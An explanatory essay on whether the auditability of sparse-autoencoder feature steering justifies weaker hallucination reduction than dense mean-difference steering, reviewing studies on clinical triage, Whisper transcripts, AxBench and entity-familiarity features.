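# Whether the auditability of sparse-feature steering justifies weaker hallucination reduction

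## Two ways to steer a model away from hallucination, and the argument between them

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal values as it generates text. The model needs no retraining, and its original behaviour returns when the steering stops. Researchers have tried two versions of steering to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent, confident falsehoods. Sparse-feature steering turns up or down one or a few internal features found by a separate small network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each feature has a short description, such as "unfamiliar name". Dense steering pushes the model along a direction computed by comparing examples of good and bad behaviour, but this computation doesn't name the direction's parts.

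Dense steering uses an unnamed direction but often works better than steering with a named feature, so a company or hospital that deploys a model may have to choose between them. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave 400 short clinical cases to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and asked it to identify the patients in danger. It caught 65 of the 144 hazards. Adding a dense vector corrected 19 of the 79 misses but spoilt 4 of the correct detections. Setting 20 hazard-related SAE features to values typical of correct detections corrected no misses and spoilt no correct detections.

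Neither number is very reliable as a general measurement. The team tested the dense vector on the same hazard cases they used to compute it, which makes it look more effective than it would on new cases. They had no ready-made SAE for this model, so they trained a small one on the 400 cases alone. Missed hazards are also related to, but not the same as, the errors that hallucination benchmarks measure, though a reply that treats an overdose as routine does make a false statement about the patient.

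One reason to hesitate over 19 against 0 is that somebody may have to answer for the intervention. Basu and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. A hospital that adds the dense vector can tell an examiner exactly how it made the vector, by subtracting the average of 79 cases from the average of 65 others, but this is a poor description of what the vector changes. The case for sparse features rests on auditability, the degree to which an outside examiner can establish what an intervention changes and check that account.

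### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false, or that its source or its knowledge does not support. Avoiding one of these failures can cause the other, as in a simple example from *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works. A passage names the previous holder of an office, and the question asks who holds it today. If the model copies the name, its answer matches the passage but is false, and if it gives the newer name, its answer is true but the passage does not support it. An intervention that makes a model rely more on the supplied text will therefore reduce unsupported statements but increase false ones whenever the text is out of date.

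In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) distinguish errors that contradict the prompt from errors that contradict the training data or reality. As an example of the first kind, they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. As an example of the second, they asked it for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

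Not every hallucination is a guess like the invented birthday. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, as evidence that models also reproduce familiar human errors, and may do so with confidence. Steering a model towards "I don't know" can plausibly stop it from inventing a birthday, but is much less likely to stop it from repeating a misconception when nothing inside the model marks that misconception as doubtful.

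### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

An abstention is a refusal to answer because the model lacks the information. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call this "knowledge refusal" in *Do I Know This Entity?* to distinguish it from refusal on safety grounds. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. It would therefore rank first on error rate alone, so any table of results needs a separate column for abstentions.

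The problem arises with real systems too. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row below follows from the other three.

| Outcome | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 54% | 76% |

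o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than the other model but makes far more errors. Huang separates coverage *C*, the share of questions that a model answers, from *R*, the error rate among those answers. The error rate over all questions is *C* × *R*, so a method can lower it by making the model's answers more accurate or just by making the model answer less often. If o4-mini had abstained at random until it matched the other model's coverage of 48%, its errors would have dropped from 75% to about 36% with no gain in knowledge, and its correct answers would have halved to about 12%. The other model did better than that on both counts, so its abstentions fell mostly on questions it would have got wrong, but a good part of the reduction in errors still comes from answering fewer questions.

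The value of an abstention depends on how the model is used. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a right answer score 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*, with the value of *t* stated in the question. A model then does best to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*. On the SimpleQA figures above, the ranking of the two models reverses once *t* passes about 0.04. The same team tested a simple mitigation on four frontier models, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Errors fell on every model, but so did right answers, so scoring the test by accuracy alone would have led to rejecting the mitigation.

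Steering invites this confusion because it can easily make a model refuse more often. Huang recommends comparing the answers to each question before and after steering. The repair rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. For the dense vector in the triage experiment, those rates are 24% and 6%. The review also shows how a combined score can mislead. DoLa, a method that contrasts the predictions of a model's later and earlier layers, raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1% on one model. Truthfulness alone fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, while informativeness rose from 69.0% to 92.4%. Inference-time intervention, a dense method that shifts selected attention components, raised the combined score from 30.5% to 42.3% on a smaller model. It also had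 the side effect of making that model worse at predicting ordinary web text, with cross-entropy rising from 2.16 to 2.41.

### Activations and the mean-difference vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers, and each activation has 3,584 numbers. Activations can carry information that never reaches the model's answer. Basu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations to separate dangerous from harmless cases, and it scored 0.982, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but the model's replies caught 45% of the hazards. Steering changes the activations to try to close this kind of gap.

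The usual dense recipe takes two sets of examples. The positive set shows the wanted behaviour (say, the model abstains when asked about an invented athlete) and the negative set shows its opposite (the model makes up a date of birth). Someone records the activations at a chosen layer for both sets, averages each set, and subtracts:

v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

This is the mean-difference vector. At run time the deployer adds it to the current activation *h*:

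h′ = h + αv

Basu and colleagues used caught hazards as positives and missed hazards as negatives, scaled *v* to length 1, and added it to the last token at layer 23 with steering strength α. The results depended heavily on α. At α = 1, the vector repaired 5 cases and spoilt 5, while a random direction of the same strength repaired 7. The 19 repairs came at α = 10.

Averaging removes random variation within the two sets but keeps every systematic difference between them, wanted or not. If the caught cases are longer or mention drugs more often, *v* will encode length and drugs as well as the intended behaviour. Basu and colleagues found a cosine of 0.50 between their vector and the direction that separates dangerous cases from harmless ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. So "hazard", the obvious name for the vector, describes it only partly, and the method doesn't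 identify what else the vector represents.

### What a sparse autoencoder adds

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a feature, has a value that measures how active it is on the current token and a direction that a deployer can add to an activation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes the hypothesis behind the method: concepts correspond to directions, and a network fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles.

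The SAE has two halves. The encoder computes the value of each feature *i* from the activation:

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the feature values, the feature directions dᵢ and a constant vector b:

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these to minimise a loss with two terms:

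L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the network could spread every activation over thousands of entries, and no single entry would need to mean anything. Some later SAEs use a learned threshold in place of the plain ReLU and penalise the number of active features instead of the sum of their values. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses that threshold.

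After an SAE is trained, a person or another model writes labels for its features, based on the texts that activate each feature most. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and named it after the bridge. An SAE yields millions of directions before anyone labels them, whereas the dense method starts with a chosen behaviour and finds a direction for it.

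Quality varies widely between SAEs. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with between 1 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features in each were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The SAE in the triage experiment had 16,384 features, with an average of 1,455 active on each token. That is hardly sparse, which is one reason to attribute the zero repairs more to that SAE than to the method.

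### Two ways to edit a feature

The simpler edit adds the feature's decoder direction to the activation, just as dense steering adds *v*:

h′ = h + αdᵢ

Ferrando and colleagues steered this way with features that respond to known and unknown entities. Their steering strengths ranged from 400 to 550, so each edit was large, about twice the length of the activation it changed.

The other edit, clamping, fixes a feature at a chosen value *k* whatever its value was before. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the procedure, which they take from the Anthropic study. First compute the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, which is everything the SAE failed to capture. Then replace fᵢ with *k*, leave the other feature values alone, decode, and add *e* back. The decoder only sums, so all the untouched terms cancel and the result is

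h′ = h + (k − fᵢ(h)) dᵢ

Clamping is thus addition with a strength that depends on the input, and it changes nothing if the feature is already at *k*. Adding the error back is essential because the edit would otherwise replace the model's activation with the SAE's approximation, and losing the difference between them could change behaviour in ways unrelated to the label.

All three edits add a vector to *h*, so the arithmetic does not make sparse steering more transparent than the others. Any advantage it has must come from what people know about dᵢ but not about *v*.

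### A worked example

Suppose each activation has two numbers instead of thousands, and the SAE has two features. Feature 1 is labeled "unfamiliar name" and has direction d₁ = (1, 0). Feature 2 is labeled "apology" and has direction d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and the cosine between them is c = 0.6. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the encoder measures how far the activation extends along each direction and subtracts a threshold, which is 1 for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2. The decoder's constant is zero.

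For h = (1.5, 2), feature 1 has the value 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and feature 2 has the value 0.9 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 2. The decoder returns 0.5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.7, 1.6), so the reconstruction error is (−0.2, 0.4).

Adding feature 1's direction with strength 3 changes the activation to (4.5, 2). If we instead clamp feature 1 to 3, the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 1.6), and restoring the error gives (4, 2). For the dense edit, if the positive examples average (3, 2) and the negative examples average (1, 1), then v = (2, 1), and adding it once to the original activation gives (3.5, 3). Running the encoder again on each new activation shows how each edit changed both features.

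| Edit | New activation | "Unfamiliar name" | "Apology" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.5, 2) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Add d₁ with α = 3 | (4.5, 2) | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Clamp feature 1 to 3 | (4, 2) | 3 | 3.5 |
| Add v with α = 1 | (3.5, 3) | 2.5 | 4 |

The clamp changed one feature value and left "apology" at 2 in the decoder's sum, but "apology" measures 3.5 on the edited activation. The increase of 1.5 is the size of the push, 2.5, times the cosine between the two feature directions, 0.6. In general, a push of size α along one unit direction moves the activation by αc along any other unit direction whose cosine with it is *c*. An examiner who reads "we raised *unfamiliar name* and nothing else" is therefore told correctly what was edited but misled about the activation that the next layer receives.

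Most pairs of features in a real dictionary would have a cosine far below 0.6, and a small shift may stay below a feature's threshold. But real steering strengths are large, and real dictionaries have many entries. At a strength of 400, a cosine of only 0.02 still means a shift of 8 along the other direction, and the same push acts on every entry at once. Whether this geometry gives useful warning of side effects is an empirical question. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) examines whether easily computed statistics of a feature, including its decoder geometry and the other features that tend to be active with it, can predict the spread of side effects before steering.

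### The argument in five premises

The case for accepting the weaker method runs as follows.

1. Sparse-feature steering reduces hallucination less than dense steering does.
2. The labels of the steered features truly say what the intervention changes.
3. An examiner can therefore foresee the intervention's side effects.
4. Dense steering cannot offer the same knowledge and foresight.
5. These gains are worth the extra hallucinations that the weaker method leaves in place.

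The conclusion that a deployer should prefer the sparse method depends on the last four premises. The first premise concerns how much hallucination reduction the deployer gives up by choosing it. If sparse steering worked equally well, the deployer would give up nothing and the conclusion would be easier to reach. The size of the gap is disputed. Simple baselines beat SAEs on AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark, but Jørgensen and Hansen recovered much of the difference by choosing and labelling features using human-tagged data.

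The other premises can fail separately, with different consequences. A false label is worse than no label, because an examiner may approve a deployment because of it. Even when the labels are true, a deployer may not foresee the side effects, as happened with the clamp in the worked example. If somebody finds a way to break a dense vector into named parts that hold up under testing, the deployer can have both the stronger effect and an account of it, and no longer has a reason to accept weaker hallucination reduction. And even if the labels are accurate, the side effects predictable and the dense vector opaque, a hospital might still reject a well-documented intervention that leaves more patients in danger. That decision depends on how many more wrong answers the model gives, how many fewer right ones, and how many questions it now declines, which a single hallucination rate does not measure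 separately.

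## How much hallucination reduction is lost

Few researchers have tried both sparse-feature and dense steering on the same model and cases and counted the remaining errors. The triage experiment by Basu and colleagues comes closest to testing the premise that sparse-feature steering is weaker, and dense steering did better in it. In two studies of speech recognition, sparse-feature steering did better. The remaining evidence comes from other tasks or from studies that tested only one of the two methods.

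### The triage experiment in detail

A physician wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of these contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. The other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 12 of these contained a hazard. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 7B missed 79 of the 144 hazards and raised 40 false alarms on the 256 harmless cases.

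For the sparse method, the team trained an SAE on layer 14 and found 3,695 features that differed between dangerous and harmless cases. Clamping the top 20 to their average values on caught hazards fixed no misses and caused no new errors. Doubling those values or clamping random features instead had the same result. For the dense method, the team added the mean-difference vector at layer 23 with five strengths. Strength 1 gave no net gain, strength 5 gave a net gain of 10 cases, and strength 10 gave 15. The 95% confidence interval for the share of misses fixed is 0% to 4.6% for the features and 16% to 34.5% for the vector, so sampling error does not explain the difference.

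The quality of the SAE might explain the zero result. It was hardly sparse, and the 400 cases supplied only 62,662 token activations to train it, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features, so it was unlikely to learn features that each stand for one thing. A ready-made SAE was available for this model, although Basu and colleagues wrote that none existed. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) used a public SAE to steer the same model. Repeating the triage experiment with that SAE would be an easy way to find out whether the zero result comes from sparse steering in general or from one bad SAE.

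The team reports that no output changed in any condition, which is strange. They describe rebuilding the activation through the SAE's decoder and do not mention adding back the reconstruction error, so even the random control should have changed the wording of some replies. They think later layers compensated for the edit, but an edit too weak to matter, or a programming error that kept it from reaching the model, would produce the same result. The experiment does not show that the sparse edit steered the model at all, so it is poor evidence about how well hazard features steer.

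The comparison also favored the dense vector. The SAE features were tested at two strengths, at a layer halfway through the model, while the dense vector was tested at five strengths, at the layer where a classifier best separated dangerous from harmless cases. If testing had stopped at strength 1, both methods would have had a net gain of zero.

The dense result has another weakness besides the overlap between the cases that produced the vector and the cases that tested it. A reply counted as catching a hazard only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". The model often advised contacting the patient's healthcare provider instead, which is sensible advice for a care coordinator, but those replies were scored as misses. With a better list, the unsteered model catches 105 of the 144 hazards, so about 40 of the 79 misses were adequate warnings whose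 wording wasn't on the original list. Basu and colleagues argue that this flaw affects steered and unsteered replies equally and therefore doesn't bias the comparison, but that is true only if steering doesn't change the wording. They used the same phrase list to sort the cases before averaging them, so their vector may partly encode the choice of phrase, and some of the 19 repairs may be changes of phrase.

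The team does not report the number of false alarms under steering. A vector that makes the model recommend urgent care more readily will catch more hazards but also alarm more people who are well, and the published figures would include only the first effect. There is some evidence that the direction matters, since a random direction at strength 5 corrected 3 misses but lost 9 detections. The team ran out of computing time before running the same control at strength 10.

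The study also tested named features in Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. The model routes its computation through 33,732 medical concepts that people named before training, so its labels do not depend on later interpretation. For each case, the team selected 20 hazard-related concepts and set them to fixed values. The best setting repaired 17 of 85 misses but spoilt 25 of 47 correct detections. Doing the same to random concepts repaired 26 and spoilt 29. Here the edits clearly reached the output, but choosing concepts by their relevance to the hazard gave no advantage over choosing them at random.

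The triage experiment is limited as evidence about hallucination in general, mainly because it tested a different kind of error. Qwen's activations separated dangerous from harmless cases almost perfectly, so the model had the information but failed to use it. A model that invents a birthday usually doesn't have the correct date, so it should abstain. The triage task had no option to abstain, so it doesn't show which method would make a model abstain at the right times.

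### Invented speech transcripts

Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, sometimes transcribes fluent sentences from recordings that contain no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tried to stop this with both dense and sparse steering. Their dense vector is the average activation on noise that Whisper correctly ignores minus the average on noise that makes it hallucinate. For the sparse method, they trained a classifier to predict hallucination from SAE feature values. They then took the features with the largest weights (25 for Whisper small and 10 for Whisper large) and pushed each one in the direction the classifier associated with silence.

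They tuned both methods on one set of noise recordings and tested them on 26,963 others. The table gives their best result for each method. Word error is the share of words the model gets wrong in clear English speech, and character error is the share of characters it gets wrong in a collection of Mandarin speech.

| Model | Steering | Hallucination rate | English word error | Mandarin character error |
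|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | None | 72.6% | 3.5% | 27.0% |
| Whisper small | Dense | 40.6% | 5.0% | 39.7% |
| Whisper small | Sparse | 14.1% | 4.5% | 93.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | None | 86.9% | 2.1% | 10.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Dense | 82.4% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Sparse | 27.3% | 3.7% | 66.2% |

Sparse steering has a large advantage on both models. On the small model, the dense method needed edits at three layers to get down to 40.6%. At the final layer alone, it got down to only 65.6%, compared with 14.1% for sparse steering. The paper reports no multi-layer dense edits for the large model, so the 82.4% there may understate what a dense vector can do.

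Sparse steering made the small model nearly useless at Mandarin, a failure that English-only tests would have missed. The team suspects this happened because the SAE had seen no Chinese speech in training. Even without steering, passing the activations through the SAE raised the small model's character error from 27% to 36% on average across layers.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found a smaller advantage. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) steered the small Whisper model with 100 SAE features and measured how often it mistook noise for speech. On three collections of noise, the unsteered rates were 33%, 26% and 51%. The dense vector reduced them to 20%, 15% and 32%, and the SAE features reduced them to 12%, 9% and 14%. The English word error rate rose from 5.1% to 5.3% with the dense vector and to 5.5% with the features.

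Two details of that study make the gap look wider than it probably is. First, the team stopped increasing the dense strength at 3, when false detections were still falling and word error had hardly changed. The dense vector had length 1, so it shifted the activation by 3. The sparse edit changed 100 feature values by 1 each, and if those features have directions of length 1 that are nearly at right angles, the total shift is about √100 = 10. The dense vector may have lost because it shifted the activation less. Second, rebuilding the activation with the SAE reduced false detections on the third collection from 51% to 36% before any steering. That accounts for 15 points of the sparse method's 37-point improvement over the unsteered model there.

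These experiments are weaker evidence about factual answers than the size of the effects suggests. When a recording contains no speech, the right transcript is always empty. Steering only has to make the model more likely to output nothing on a certain type of input, which is like teaching a model to abstain on questions it can never answer. A factual assistant has to abstain on some questions and answer others that look much the same. Both teams also counted hallucinations using Whisper's own confidence scores, without reading the transcripts. They chose features by classifier weight, without needing to label them, so the sparse method's success here did not depend on anyone understanding what it changed.

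### Image descriptions and conflicting texts

Models that describe images also hallucinate, for example by mentioning an object that is not in the picture. Hua, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, found SAE directions associated with faithful and unfaithful descriptions. Steering along the faithful direction reduced hallucination and steering along the other increased it, which is good evidence that the directions have a causal role. The method clearly outperformed existing decoding methods, which change how the model picks its next word and leave the activations alone. These results show that sparse steering can reduce this kind of error, but not whether a mean-difference vector would have worked better. An image description can also be checked against the picture, whereas a question about a person's birthday often comes with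 no source to check the answer against.

Evidence on whether models follow supplied text has the same gap. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, studied cases where a passage contradicts what the model learned in training. They replaced the correct answer in each question's passage with a different one and kept the questions on which the model still gave the original answer. They counted steering as successful if the model switched to the answer in the passage.

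Zhang and colleagues aimed to steer with fewer features than earlier sparse methods, which select features whose values correlate with following the passage and often find more than 50 in a single layer. They turned up each candidate feature on its own, recorded which others became more active, and kept the ones that became more active when many others were turned up. On Gemma 2 9B, this left eight. Averaged over three models and two datasets, their method succeeded on 67% of questions, compared with 57% for the best method with many features and 14% for a prompt-based method. More than half of the ten-point improvement comes from one model on one dataset, where the older method chose its layers badly.

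Steering had side effects on questions where the passage and the model's memory agreed. The unsteered models followed the passage 99.6% of the time on these questions, compared with 85% when steering used many features and 97% when it used few. A short list of features is easier to inspect, and in this case it also steered more strongly and with smaller side effects than a long one, so simplifying a sparse edit doesn't have to reduce performance.

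This study had no mean-difference baseline, so it doesn't show what a deployer loses by avoiding dense steering. Its definition of success also conflicts with factual accuracy. The passage contains a planted false answer, and the model usually gives the true one before the edit, so a successful edit usually replaces a true answer with a false one that the passage supports. Favouring the passage is right for a system that summarises trustworthy documents, but it would be harmful in one that retrieves pages of uncertain quality. The results also don't show whether the same features could help a model answer from memory.

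### AxBench and the reply to it

The belief that dense steering works better owes much to *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which does not measure hallucination. The task is to make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The benchmark used 500 concepts from existing SAE feature labels at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models.

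Prompting scored 0.894, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, scored 0.615. The dense mean-difference vector scored 0.239, and the SAE features scored 0.165, about 70% of the dense score. Both steering methods scored far below prompting, and the gap between them is about a tenth of the gap between SAE features and prompting. A deployer who only wanted the strongest effect on this task would have no reason to use either steering method.

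Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that wrong labels were causing the low scores. Steering with a mislabelled feature scores low even if its effect is strong and consistent, because it produces a different concept from the one on the label. They relabelled features of Gemma 2 9B using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's words on which it was active, predicted the tag whenever that share passed a threshold, and checked the predictions against the users' tags. They filtered out rare tags and any features that seemed unlikely to influence the output, then kept the 50 best matches in each forum. They tried 20 steering strengths for each feature and chose the best by cross-validation.

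On several forums, the relabelled features came close to the LoRA score. Prompting still scored higher, mainly because steering damages fluency and instruction following. When outputs were rated only for the presence of the concept, features scored nearly as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for production.

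The reply shows that bad labels caused much of the poor score, but the comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. The LoRA figure comes from the original benchmark, with its original concepts, and nobody retrained LoRA on the Stack Exchange topics. Those topics seem to be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them, which Jørgensen and Hansen attribute to simpler labels. LoRA and the mean-difference vector might well have improved too.

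Their account of the original tuning is also doubtful. They write that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the best strength for each concept on half of the instructions and scoring it on the other half. The improvement is therefore more likely to come from better labels and features than from better tuning.

This result is also hard to carry over to hallucination because Jørgensen and Hansen tested only topics for which they had found a good SAE feature. A deployer has to start with the behaviour they want to change, and the SAE may not have a good feature for it. For example, an SAE with excellent features for baseball and European history may have none that reliably marks an answer as a guess.

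### Tasks on which sparse steering wins

On some other tasks, sparse steering of language models has matched or beaten dense steering. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that steering with a single feature associated with reasoning beat steering with mean differences on mathematical benchmarks and matched it on an instruction-following test. Xie used only one feature because many of the top-ranked features responded to things like punctuation. At constant strength, feature steering often made the model repeat a single word, so Xie let the strength decay from token to token. Assogba and colleagues found that sparse steering, often with tens to hundreds of features, made four chat models more resistant to jailbreaks than dense steering did for the same loss of general usefulness.

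It may seem odd that sparse steering can win at all, because every fixed sparse edit is also a dense edit. Assogba and colleagues make this explicit for their own method. If an edit adds a fixed amount Δᵢ to each feature *i* in a chosen set S, the decoder turns the whole change into one vector:

h′ = h + α Σ_{i∈S} Δᵢ dᵢ = h + αu

A fixed sparse edit adds the same vector every time, so the deployer can compute that vector once, discard the SAE, and add it like any other steering vector. The best dense vector at that layer is therefore always at least as good as the best fixed sparse edit. When sparse steering works better, the mean difference must have been a poor way to find a dense vector, probably because it included unwanted differences between the two sets of examples, which feature selection removed. When dense steering works better, the SAE may have lacked a direction that mattered,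 or the researchers may have picked the wrong features.

So the first premise compares two methods for finding steering directions, and whether it holds can depend on the data available to each. A mean difference over a few dozen badly matched examples is easy to beat, and so is an SAE trained on 400 short texts.

### What makes a comparison unfair

The most common problem in these comparisons is the choice of steering strength. The same α can have very different effects in two methods, as the AudioSAE experiment shows, and a carefully tuned method will usually beat one tested at a few default values. Basu and colleagues gave the dense method a wider range of strengths than the sparse method, and the dense method did better. AudioSAE gave the dense method too narrow a range, and there the sparse method did better.

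The way equal strength is defined can affect how two edits compare. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, tested two definitions on a simple grammar task. They edited 12 SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B to make it prefer "are" to "is", or the reverse, in 304 sentences, and the edit succeeded in 175 of them. They then recalculated the feature values with a different method, using the same dictionary, and scaled the new edit to match the original. When they gave the two edits the same vector length, 11 of the 175 successes disappeared and one new success appeared. When they instead made the edits change the model's next-word probabilities by the same amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, every result agreed with the original. On a small set of sentences about "himself" and "herself", however, matching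 the length separately at each word gave the closest agreement.

This experiment did not include mean-difference vectors, but any comparison of sparse and dense steering involves the same choice between matching the methods by vector length and matching them by how much they degrade the model. For a deployer, matching by degradation makes more sense. Assogba and colleagues limited how much general ability a method could lose, then took each method's best result within that limit. An equivalent test for hallucination would let each method lose, say, 2% of the right answers and compare how many wrong answers it removes.

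Surface cues in benchmarks can also favour one method over the other. Suppose the true answers in a truthfulness benchmark are on average longer and more cautious than the false ones. The mean difference between true and false answers will then contain a direction for long, cautious answers. Adding it raises the benchmark score by making the model more likely to choose such answers, but it will do little for a question whose true answer is short and blunt. The dense method is more exposed to this problem than a single SAE feature, and a classifier that picks features by how well they predict the benchmark's labels is exposed in the same way. The phrase list in the triage experiment is probably an example. To check for the problem, researchers can compute the vector on one benchmark and test it on another with differently written answers, or rewrite the false answers to match the true ones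 in length and tone.

A table that counts abstentions as successes will also favour whichever method pushes the model harder towards refusal. In an extreme case from the Whisper study, a model hallucinated less because it had stopped working. Sparse steering at the first layer of the small model cut the hallucination rate from 73% to under 1%, but raised the word error rate on clear English speech to 124% (the rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors). The team did not recommend this setting, but someone who saw only the hallucination rates would have picked it.

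### The size of the loss

In the triage experiment, dense steering gained 15 correct detections among 144 hazards and sparse steering gained none. Taken at face value, this means a deployer who chose the sparse method would give up about 10 percentage points of detection. The real loss could be smaller if part of the dense gain came from reusing the same cases or from changes in wording, and a properly trained SAE might recover some of the rest. The AxBench gap was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 2, on a task that has little to do with truth. On Whisper, sparse steering did better than dense steering, with a hallucination rate 26 points lower on the small model and 55 points lower on the large one.

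No single number fits all of these results, and averaging them would be meaningless. But if the sparse edit does no harm, the most a deployer can lose by choosing it is the gain that dense steering would have made over no steering. That gain has been modest where researchers have measured it on text. It was 10 points in the triage experiment and about 12 points for inference-time intervention on TruthfulQA, where the score combined truthfulness and informativeness. SteeringSafety found that dense vectors reduce hallucination unevenly across models, so a deployer loses almost nothing by choosing the sparse edit on a model where the dense vector hardly helps.

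A loss of up to about ten points is therefore a reasonable planning figure for text, though with low confidence. None of these studies compared the two methods on factual questions with a well-trained SAE, strengths tuned on separate questions, and separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The claim that sparse steering reduces hallucination less is false for at least one speech model, and for language models it is a plausible guess until someone runs this test on the model in question.

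## A test case: features for known and unknown entities

To reduce hallucination in a way an examiner can follow, a deployer needs a feature that shows when the model doesn't know something. The best-known candidates are two features that Ferrando and colleagues found in the small model Gemma 2 2B. One is active on names the model can recall facts about, and the other on names it can't. Both are easy to describe and check, and turning up the second makes the model abstain. This should therefore be the most favorable case for accepting a weaker effect in return for auditability.

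### Finding features for familiarity

Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. A real but obscure film can therefore count as unknown. The sorting is a little noisy, because a model can correctly guess an attribute of an entity it has no information about.

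They then recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each name. For feature *j* and entity type *t*, the separation score is

s(j, t) = share of unknown entities with *j* active − share of known entities with *j* active

with the sign reversed when looking for a known-entity feature. They wanted a feature that worked for all four types, so they gave each feature its lowest score across the types and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. Suppose one feature is active on 95% of unknown players and 5% of known ones, but on 30% of unknown songs and 20% of known ones. Its lowest score is 0.10, so it loses to a feature that scores 0.50 on every type. They also dropped any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens, since it probably responds to something broader than names.

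The known-entity feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 song titles released after the model's training data ended, unknown-entity features were active more often and known-entity features less often, as expected.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested both features on 800 entities that had not been used to select them. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector correctly ranks a random pair of one known and one unknown entity, where 0.5 is chance. The known-entity feature scored 0.874 and the unknown-entity feature 0.745. The unknown-entity feature, which a deployer would turn up to cause abstention, is therefore the weaker detector and ranks about one pair in four incorrectly.

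### Steering towards abstention

For the steering test, Ferrando and colleagues switched to the chat version of the model and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. They added the unknown-entity direction to the last token of the name and to the tokens that end the user's instruction. Abstentions rose to nearly 100% for all four types. Adding the known-entity direction lowered them slightly. In another test, they edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, and abstentions dropped sharply.

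In one example, the unsteered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but invented an answer when steered along the known-entity direction. In another, the model declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player when steered along the unknown-entity direction.

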